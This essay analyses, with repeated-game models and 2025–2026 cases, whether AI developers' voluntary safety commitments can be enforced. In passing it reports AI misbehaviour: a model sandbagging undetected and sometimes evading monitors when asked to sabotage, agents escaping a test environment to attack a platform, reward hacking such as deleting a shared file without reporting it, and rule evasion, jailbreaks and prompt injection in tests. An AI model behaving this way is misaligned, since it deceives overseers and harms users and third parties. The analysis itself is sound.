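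It also matters whether outsiders can tell who is to blame. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes two partners who share the proceeds of a project. Each can see whether the project succeeds, but not how hard the other works. After a failure they can't tell which of them was lazy, so they can only punish both. For one set of payoffs, each partner would get about 0.36 per period if both put in the ideal effort, and 0.27 if they worked together only once. Repeating the project can raise each partner's payoff from 0.27 to at most 0.30, however patient they are, as long as they discount the future at all.

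Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that patient players can achieve far more when the evidence helps show who deviated. Their main condition is that, for any two players, a deviation by one must not produce the same pattern of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. If the condition holds and the players are patient enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. After a bad signal, they can transfer value from the likely deviator to another player instead of destroying it.

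This condition often holds for AI developers, because a missing safety report or a failed safeguard usually involves a named model from a named company. It would fail if criminals used an AI system in a serious attack and nobody could establish whose model it was. Governments might then tighten the rules for every developer, including the careful ones, much as a price war hurts all the cartel's members.

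A customer and a developer also differ from the two partners because only the developer's conduct is hard to see, while everyone can observe whether the hospital signs. Radner and colleagues note that when only one side's conduct is hidden, patient parties can get very close to the ideal outcome. The hospital could pay a bonus after a clean year and demand a discount after a bad one instead of ending the contract.

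That solution works only if the customer also thinks ahead. A government or a large business may qualify, but most users choose the best product available today. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2002) gives an example in which a long-lived player faces a series of short-sighted partners. The player earns 2 a period by treating a trusting partner well and 3 by cheating one. If a bad signal follows cheating 70% of the time and honest conduct 10% of the time, the player can average at most 1.83 a period in any equilibrium, even if it is extremely patient. The shortfall of 0.17 equals pg/(q − p), the cost of false alarms in the simpler model.

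Could a more ingenious punishment deter much larger gains? Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a general limit, which holds for public and private signals alike:

deviation gain ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance )

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the distribution of signals. With two possible signals, it equals (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), which is 1 for the stronger noisy signal and 0.11 for the weaker one. Payoff variance measures how much the player's earnings vary in equilibrium. It matters because a player whose earnings never change loses nothing after a bad signal.

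If a developer earns 1 when trusted and nothing otherwise, keeps its promise whenever outsiders trust it, and has a δ of 0.9, then by the formula no punishment can deter a gain of 3 or more with the stronger noisy signal, or of 1 or more with the weaker one. Permanent loss of trust deters gains of up to 1.42 and 0.47 respectively. Better-designed punishments might deter somewhat larger gains, but nothing close to the 9 that perfect detection allows. Sugaya and Wolitzky's result also applies to more complicated cases, and it implies that cooperation becomes impossible when detectability is very small compared with 1 − δ, the rate at which players discount the future.

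### Building and losing a reputation

So far we have assumed that outsiders know the developer will break its promise whenever it gains by doing so. In reality, they may suspect that it would keep its word regardless, perhaps because its founders sincerely fear the technology. Even a small chance of this can help a self-interested developer, which can gradually win trust by imitating a principled one.

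Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, showed that reputation works even with noisy signals. If outsiders can eventually tell kinds of conduct apart statistically, a very patient player can expect to earn almost as much as if it had publicly committed to its best strategy. In the example from Cripps and colleagues, it could expect an average close to 2, above the limit of 1.83.

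But that is an average calculated at the start of the relationship. Cripps and colleagues proved that an ordinary player's reputation disappears in the long run, because outsiders almost certainly learn that the player is ordinary, unless the conduct it is known for would have been worthwhile even without the reputation.

This happens because one bad signal does little to change outsiders' view of a developer they already trust. Suppose they are 99% sure that a developer always keeps its promise and give a 1% chance that it always breaks it. With the stronger noisy signal, one bad signal raises that 1% to only about 4%, so the developer can occasionally breach its promise with almost no damage to its reputation. But if it breaches often, the bad signals add up, and three in a row would raise the 1% to 39%.

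*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) finds a similar effect in a two-period model of an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. If the user assumes that the agent reports its confidence honestly, she interprets a failure as an honest mistake. The agent then has nothing to lose by exaggerating, so honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in either period. The paper studies an AI agent, not a company, but a developer whose word nobody questions would have the same incentive to exaggerate.

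If every breach is certain to be detected, a developer's reputation can last forever, because a single breach would show that it isn't incorruptible and end that reputation. If breaches are hidden, outsiders learn nothing from the developer's conduct, so its reputation depends on other things, such as what its leaders say. Reputations wear away slowly only when signals are noisy. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a lasting reputation then needs something to renew outsiders' uncertainty about what kind of player they face. A new chief executive might do this, since the public would have to start judging the company again.

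### How well AI developers fit the model

The enforcement condition assumes that the developer loses everything it earns from being trusted after a bad signal. That is unlikely in an industry with few large developers, because customers who leave one have to choose among a handful of others, whose products may be worse and whose promises may be no more reliable. If only a fifth of those earnings depended on keeping the promise, perfect detection would deter gains from a breach of up to 1.8 instead of 9, which would no longer be enough in the hospital example.

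Outsiders also have to act together, but each customer who leaves bears the full cost of switching. The model leaves out this difficulty because it represents all outsiders as a single party that always withdraws its trust when it should.

That simplification also assumes that everyone sees the same signal. When people receive different private evidence, they cannot rely on one another to respond. *Introduction to repeated games with private monitoring* (Kandori, 2002) attributes much of the difficulty of such games to this lack of common information. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) shows that a patient seller may gain nothing from good conduct if each buyer can see only a few of its past actions. The simple model also leaves out how often developers report and how long it takes to discover breaches.

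In a fast-growing industry, the value of trust (v) and the temptation to breach (g) also change over time. If both grow by 5% a period, future trust becomes more valuable, and the stronger noisy signal can deter breaches that would gain a developer up to 1.90 times its current earnings, instead of 1.42 times. Growth therefore helps enforcement as long as the temptation doesn't grow faster than the value of trust.

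If the temptation does grow faster, the promise will eventually stop being worth keeping. If everyone can foresee when that will happen, trust fails from the start, just as it does in a game with a known final round. This holds even if the industry never ends.

An uncertain ending weakens enforcement less than a known one. If there is a 20% chance after each period that future trust will stop mattering, the developer behaves as if its discount factor were 0.72 instead of 0.9. Perfect detection then deters gains of up to 2.57, and the stronger noisy signal deters gains of up to 0.61, so the developer in the hospital example would benefit overall from even a checkable breach.

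The calculation also assumes that the developer's choices do not affect how the game ends. If breaking the promise makes the developer more likely to win a decisive lead, g includes part of the value of winning, which may be far greater than anything the developer could earn from ordinary customers.

### Voluntary commitments in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two teams to finish a new AI technology, which takes about 100 rounds of development. In each round, a team can work safely at a cost of 1 and a speed of 1, or skip the precautions and work at a speed of 1.5 at no cost. In the main example, the teams share a market benefit of 4 per round, or about 400 over the race, but the prize for finishing first is 10,000. Skipping precautions can cause a disaster that wipes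 out the risk-taker's benefits.

At these speeds, the teams in the model are better off taking risks if the probability of disaster is below 33% and working safely if it is above 78%, and in both cases they tend to do so on their own. Between these values, they would be better off if both worked safely, but teams that skip precautions tend to outcompete those that don't. Punishing all unsafe work could help in this middle range, but it would also slow down races below 33%, where taking risks is beneficial in the model.

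Han and colleagues propose a voluntary pledge instead. Before the race, a team can offer to work safely, and the agreement takes effect only if the other team joins. A team that declines may skip precautions without penalty. If a team joins and then breaks the pledge, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. In one version, the violator's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and the punishing team's speed falls from 1 to 0.7.

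In the model, many teams adopt different strategies and copy the ones that do well. Some pledge and keep their word, some pledge and cheat, and some decline to pledge. Others keep their own pledge but leave the burden of punishing cheats to someone else. Having an outside institution punish cheats avoids this free-riding. Pledges backed by punishment, whether from rivals or an institution, produce more safe work in the middle range and leave teams free to take risks in the lowest range. Han and colleagues conclude that such pledges benefit society throughout the short races they study.

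This is encouraging for voluntary commitments, but the punishment is much stronger than lost trust because it directly slows the violator in a race where nearly all the money comes from finishing first. A developer that lost only its customers' trust could lose its whole share of the 400 and still gain far more by winning the 10,000.

The model also assumes that teams always detect a broken pledge and never punish an innocent team, so q is 1 and p is 0. With the stronger noisy signal, a violator would be penalized in only 40% of rounds and an honest team in 10%. The incentive to keep the pledge in any one round would then be 30% as strong as in the model, and it would disappear if the breach were hidden.

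The model also assumes that in a disaster the risk-taker loses its benefits and nobody outside the race is harmed, which is why skipping precautions can count as socially desirable at a one-in-four chance of disaster. The frontier developers' promises are mainly about harm to other people, such as harm from biological weapons and cyberattacks. Counting that harm would shrink the range in which taking risks is desirable, so more races would depend on pledges whose breaches someone can detect.

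## Breaches anyone can check

A breach is easiest to check when the developer has promised to publish something specific by a specific time. Outsiders then need only the promise, the date and the published document, if any. Four kinds of promise come close to this.

| Promise | What anyone can check | What the developer can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by a set date | Whether a document appeared in time | Whether a draft counts |
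| Publish a safety report with each major release | The dates of the release and the report | Whether the release was major, or a release at all |
| Include named contents in the report | Whether the report contains them | Whether it promised to publish them there |
| Announce changes to a policy | Whether the text differs from an older copy | Whether the change was important enough to announce |

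All four commitments concern documents, so a developer could keep every one and still test its models badly. They matter because outsiders have little other evidence for judging the testing.

### The Seoul deadline

Several signatories of the Seoul commitments published their safety frameworks around the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, reported from Paris that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had released frameworks and that Google DeepMind had updated its existing one. The timing suggests that a deadline anyone can check affects what companies do, although the summit also gave them an audience.

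Other signatories published no framework. METR's index lists Mistral AI and Zhipu without one, and both signed in Seoul, so the deadline applied to them and anyone can establish that they missed it. More companies may have missed it, because a signatory that published late would no longer be listed as lacking a framework.

xAI is harder to classify. It published a draft in February 2025 that "largely consisted of placeholders", according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, and a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and accuses them of violations, so this is a critic's description. If it is accurate, xAI missed the deadline in substance, since the Seoul promise was to set out thresholds for intolerable risk and not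 merely to publish a file with the right title. But the company could still point to a document from the right month.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The most detailed dispute over the contents of a safety report concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its separate May 2026 policy for the Californian and European rules. The framework sorts severe risks into four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It rates how dangerous a model's abilities are in tiers from one to three.

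In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times that year, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It published a system card for each, but none assigned the model a tier in any of the four categories. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and requires only that they follow them.

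OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had rated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and it described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so a rating under it can't replace the missing tier.

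Anyone can check that the tiers are missing, but it is less clear that OpenAI promised to publish them. The company says that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but it never expressly commits to publishing the results. The accusation is weakest for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI never defined any tiers for it. OpenAI also calls its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except those concerning AI self-improvement.

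Other passages support the Midas Project's position. OpenAI says that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk, and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting when a model launches. Most readers would expect those details to include the tier.

In one category, cyber offense, readers can work out a model's tier for themselves. A model reaches Tier 3 if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra's abilities in nearly the same terms to explain why OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity.

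The accusation is strongest for loss of control, because the rest of the card doesn't make up for the omission. A Tier 2 model can, among other things, "reliably" evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. According to the card, Astra went undetected when it deliberately underperformed in tests that encouraged it to do so, and could "sometimes" evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. An outsider can't tell from these results whether OpenAI considers Astra a Tier 1 or a Tier 2 model.

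On balance, OpenAI left out something its framework would lead readers to expect, but it may not have broken the framework's literal wording. A sentence in the framework such as "we will publish each model's tier in its system card" would have settled whether this was a breach.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed course soon afterwards. The Astra card's change log lists six updates up to 29 September, none of which adds tiers. In November the company again used the Preparedness Framework to rate its two new models. It rated both "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, and rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement as well (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The self-improvement rating covers part of what OpenAI means by loss of control, but not a model's ability to deceive or to escape monitoring. No ruling or fine over the missing tiers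 appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### Arguments about what a promise covers

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. At that level, its Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI hadn't put those safeguards in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that they were needed only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Gallagher adds that OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure that kind of autonomy. If so, the duty to add safeguards depended on a condition that OpenAI itself couldn't test well.

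Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, both concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. But neither has the authority to decide the question, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model ships.

Many of these arguments depend on what counts as a release. Google justified the missing report for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model experimental. OpenAI avoided that argument with GPT-5.6 by publishing a system card for the preview, which also said that the company planned to publish an updated version at general release. The word "preview" could still matter in the dispute over tiers, because OpenAI's framework refers to reporting "when a model launches". If a preview isn't a launch, only two of the three releases count.

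An update to an existing model raises the same problem. On 12 February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the launch.

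That improvement seems material. But Google had promised to evaluate the model, and outsiders could see only that it hadn't published any new evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model.

Numerical limits leave less room for argument about whether a developer has breached them. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models state what they believe to be true. According to Gallagher, the company released Grok Code Fast 1 one week later, which scored 71.9%. Anyone could compare the two figures. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act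 on a user's behalf, as coding models often do.

Unless xAI's framework had an exception for coding models, this was a checkable breach of a deployment limit, and so more serious than a late document. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have made its model more honest because of the limit, or it may have adjusted the model until it passed this particular test, and we can't tell which from the score.

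### What a complete report leaves unchecked

A reader can see whether a safety report contains a section on a given risk, but usually can't tell whether it is accurate. For example, the Astra card came out on 3 September with results from HealthBench, a test of how well models answer medical questions. On 22 September, OpenAI replaced Astra's scores, which were wrong because it had run the original evaluations with the wrong configuration.

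OpenAI found the mistake and publicly recorded the correction, as developers should. A dishonest developer could have left the wrong scores in place with little risk, because outsiders could have noticed only by repeating the tests under the same conditions.

This limits what critics can achieve by demanding longer lists of required contents. If outsiders punish missing sections but can't judge the ones that appear, a developer can avoid punishment by adding a vague section. xAI's placeholders were a crude example, and a better-written section with as little content would be harder to spot. Demands for specific figures, such as a score on a named test, are harder to satisfy with vague text than demands for a discussion of a risk.

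### Changing a promise openly

Developers can also legitimately avoid keeping a promise by revising it first. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action on catastrophic risks from AI, found that several had done so. For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They relied mostly on public documents and a survey that five companies completed.

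Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. Mistral objected that the institute's approach penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls.

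Several of the reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI, and a different panel might have given different grades. That matters less for the finding about pauses, because anyone with the old and new versions of a policy can check it by comparing them.

Companies make some policy changes more openly than others. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) says that the companies "quietly" backed away from their safety protocols. That description doesn't fit Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which Holden Karnofsky defended in public at length. But if a company replaces a policy on its website without comment, outsiders can detect the change only if somebody kept a copy. The Midas Project runs a public dashboard of policy changes partly for this reason.

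Openly revising a commitment does less harm than breaching it because it gives people warning. If a developer announces in March that it will stop testing for a certain danger, a hospital can refuse to renew its contract in April. Without the announcement, the hospital would go on relying on tests that no longer happen. A warning is less useful when it comes late. OpenAI allows itself 30 days after a material change to its governance framework to publish the change and its reasons, and during that time outsiders could be relying on a rule the company has already dropped.

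Should outsiders punish a revision as they would a breach? Critics have a good reason to want some punishment. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's July 2024 prediction that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". If revision goes unpunished, a developer never has to break its word. It can keep a promise while that is easy and rewrite it once that becomes difficult, which is when the promise was supposed to matter.

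Anthropic's old policy, however, could have forced the company to slow down while its rivals carried on, and Karnofsky said that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic gave in. But a developer that did would have committed a hidden breach, which is worse for outsiders than an honest announcement that the policy had changed.

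The enforcement model helps reconcile these arguments. In the earlier example, a patient developer (δ = 0.9) earns 1 per period while outsiders trust it. Suppose an observed breach costs the developer all its later earnings, and a revision costs it a fifth of them. The present values of those losses are 9 and 1.8. If the developer could make a one-time gain of 3 by escaping its promise, the results are as follows.

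| | Cost of breach | Cost of revision | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable breach, revision free | 9 | 0 | Revises |
| Checkable breach, revision costs a fifth | 9 | 1.8 | Revises |
| Checkable breach, revision costs half | 9 | 4.5 | Keeps the promise |
| Hidden breach, revision free | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Hidden breach, revision costs a fifth | 0 | 1.8 | Breaches in secret |

Punishing a developer for revising a promise strengthens the promise when anyone can check for breaches. The developer can escape the promise by breaking it or revising it, and will choose whichever brings the lighter punishment, so the promise is only as strong as the punishment for revising it. When breaches are hidden, punishing revision makes it more attractive to break the promise secretly and doesn't make the developer keep it. Outsiders should therefore be stricter about changes to publication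 promises than about changes to promises whose triggers only the developer can see. A company that drops a promise to publish safety reports can't easily argue that it would otherwise have had to break the promise secretly.

The timing of a revision matters, as does what the company offers in exchange. A company that lowers a threshold's requirements a year before any of its models comes near the threshold may have learned something about the risk, whereas one that does so in the week its newest model crosses the threshold has probably learned how burdensome they are to meet. Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause, which depended largely on its own judgement of its models and safeguards, but its current policy contains a schedule for Risk Reports. The schedule requires less of the company than the promise to pause did, but it is easier to enforce because anyone can check it.

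### Whether visible breaches cost anything

Visible breaches have brought public criticism. Journalists wrote about the missing Gemini report, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter about it, and reviewers gave low grades to companies with weak policies. Companies don't necessarily lose money, staff or freedom to act as a result. Wildeford thinks companies can withdraw from voluntary commitments and "face minimal immediate repercussions", and Gallagher is similarly pessimistic. Both may well be right, but neither cites a study that measures the effect of a broken safety promise on customers, hiring or share prices.

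Such a study would be difficult. Economists often measure the cost of bad news by comparing a company's share price in the following days with the price expected from the wider market's movements. For Google, much larger influences, such as advertising revenue, would probably hide the effect of a late safety report. Customer numbers would also be hard to interpret, because a missing report usually comes with a new and better model. Usage may rise after the breach because the product improved, so researchers would have to estimate how much faster it would have grown if the report had appeared on time.

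The evidence on whether employees can hold a company to its promises is mixed. After staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that Google later dismissed employees who protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Staff had won the promise but couldn't make Google keep it. However, the promise concerned how customers use AI rather than testing or reporting, and a shortage of leading researchers might give today's staff more influence.

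Regulators have imposed no known penalty for any of the visible breaches described here. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for OpenAI, valued at $730 billion according to Gallagher.

The strongest official response so far followed a different kind of failure. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating unfair competition law.

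The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight when it did not. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. The state's central allegations concern escaped agents and misleading assurances, not missing tiers. The suit burdens OpenAI whatever its outcome, but the state brought it after an attack on another company, and customers could not have checked the assurances beforehand.

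A visible breach might still lead to legal liability later. Wildeford notes that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a voluntary safety practice can become part of the legal standard of reasonable care. If most developers publish test results with each release, a company that doesn't could have that omission used against it in court after an accident. This makes it more worrying when leading companies weaken a promise together, because they may also lower the standard a court would later apply to them.

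A small punishment should be enough to deter a checkable breach. If each period in the enforcement model is a year, a permanent 1% loss of earnings outweighs any one-time gain of less than 9% of a year's earnings, or about a month's worth. Adding a risk tier to a system card costs far less than that. A developer that leaves the tier out probably expects almost no punishment, unless it sincerely reads its promise differently or would rather not publish the tier.

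## Breaches outsiders can only infer

Developers have also promised to evaluate their models thoroughly, red-team them and protect them with strong safeguards. By publishing test results for a model, they imply that users will get the model they tested. When developers break these promises about quality, outsiders usually see only noisy signals.

Few of the promises specify how much testing is enough, and outsiders see little of the testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues conclude in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders "lack reliable ways to judge" whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

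### What developers disclose about their testing

Outsiders usually have four kinds of evidence about how thoroughly a developer tested a model, and each can mislead in both directions.

| Evidence | How it can look good after poor testing | How it can look bad after good testing |
|---|---|---|
| Description of methods | A developer can describe weak tests at length | It may hold back details that would help attackers |
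| Hours spent | Unskilled or repetitive testing finds little | Experts and automated tools need less time |
| Effort to bring out a dangerous ability | Testers may have tried hard with the wrong method | Testers can stop once the model has shown the ability |
| Outside testers named | They may have had little time or access | The developer may have agreed not to name them |

How hard the testers tried matters to readers mainly when the result is reassuring. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon, it can do so, however little effort the testers made.

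The name of an outside tester means little unless readers also know what the tester could do. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives some of this information. It labels METR's September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership with the developer, and its 2025 report on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. A partnership usually brings better access, but it also gives the tester a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026, when *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported widespread questions about the evaluators'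 independence and the state of their science.

### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what developers should report about tests of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

- **Threat:** which danger the test is relevant to, which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question.
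- **Test design:** the number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and how testers tried to bring out its abilities.
- **Performance:** the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
- **Baseline:** how human experts did on the same test, or another useful comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the developer's conclusions, what would have proved them wrong, how long it had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

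Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write STREAM, and they sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a test of long-form questions. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19.

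Every report failed the same seven criteria. None gave sample questions, a full account of how testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what would have proved its conclusions wrong. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, so most others were probably worse. But the companies published these reports before STREAM existed, and nobody had promised to follow it.

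A test run in good faith can hide a real increase in ability, as one example from the comparison shows. OpenAI tested o3 on solving problems in virology experiments, using a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. It scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The first version may have been too easy to tell the two models apart. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

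Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test. Google may have tested the model well, but a reader of its report would not have learned that the model was performing at about an expert's level.

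Safety reports have since covered more subjects. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol has sections on internal deployment, AI self-improvement and resistance to jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). But a card can cover all these subjects and still lack the details that STREAM calls for.

Users don't seem to reward good documentation, at least for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card and about three-quarters had safety-specific fields, but the safety sections often warned of harmful content without describing any test. A model's download count had almost no connection with the number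 of safety and governance terms in its card. Counting terms is a crude way to measure documentation, but the result gives little reason to expect customers to punish developers for thin reports.

### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders can also test models themselves. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in. This ability is worrying, but it isn't evidence of poor safeguards, because AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The results show what the models could do if those safeguards failed.

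*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that companies should test models before adding safeguards, to measure the danger, and again afterward, to measure the protection. Outsiders who compare a score from before safeguards were added with one from after could wrongly conclude that the developer had misreported its results.

Even two tests of the same kind can give different results. OpenAI points out that an agent's performance depends partly on the "harness", the surrounding software that lets it use tools, keep track of information and recover from mistakes. If an outside tester with a better harness gets a much higher score than the developer did, the developer may have been careless, or the tester may have found a technique that nobody knew when the model came out.

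The broadest recent set of independent results comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched at the beginning of December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system instead of doing the job properly. The tracker reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes one scenario in which an agent was supposed to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

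| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide. The true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The gap between the top and the bottom, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

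But a high score doesn't prove that a developer neglected its tests. Google presumably applies similar testing rules to all its models, yet their scores range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The differences probably come more from how it trained each model than from how it tested them. A developer could also have found the cheating itself, published it and released the model anyway. That wouldn't breach a commitment unless the developer had promised to keep cheating below some limit, as xAI did for lying on the MASK test.

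The ranking also depends on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a reason for some caution, though not evidence that it favours its clients.

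Some cheating may be normal even in carefully tested models. AISI ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An automated monitor checked each model's reasoning and actions for rule-breaking. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. These rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's, which cover cheating on ordinary tasks rather than rule-breaking in hacking exercises.

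Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models' safeguards. In its November 2026 competition, attacks succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 231 attempts. A single successful jailbreak is therefore very weak evidence that a developer skimped on safeguards. The success rate is more informative, but someone still has to decide how low it must be for the safeguards to count as strong.

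### Failures after release

Failures in ordinary use are noisy signals too. The project Reward Hacking in the Wild has gathered 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, mostly by doing more than the user asked or otherwise departing from what the user wanted. Nobody has verified these reports. In *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, the project reports that an AI classifier rated about 41% of them as harmless and 3.4% as severe. METR's much stricter catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains only 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention.

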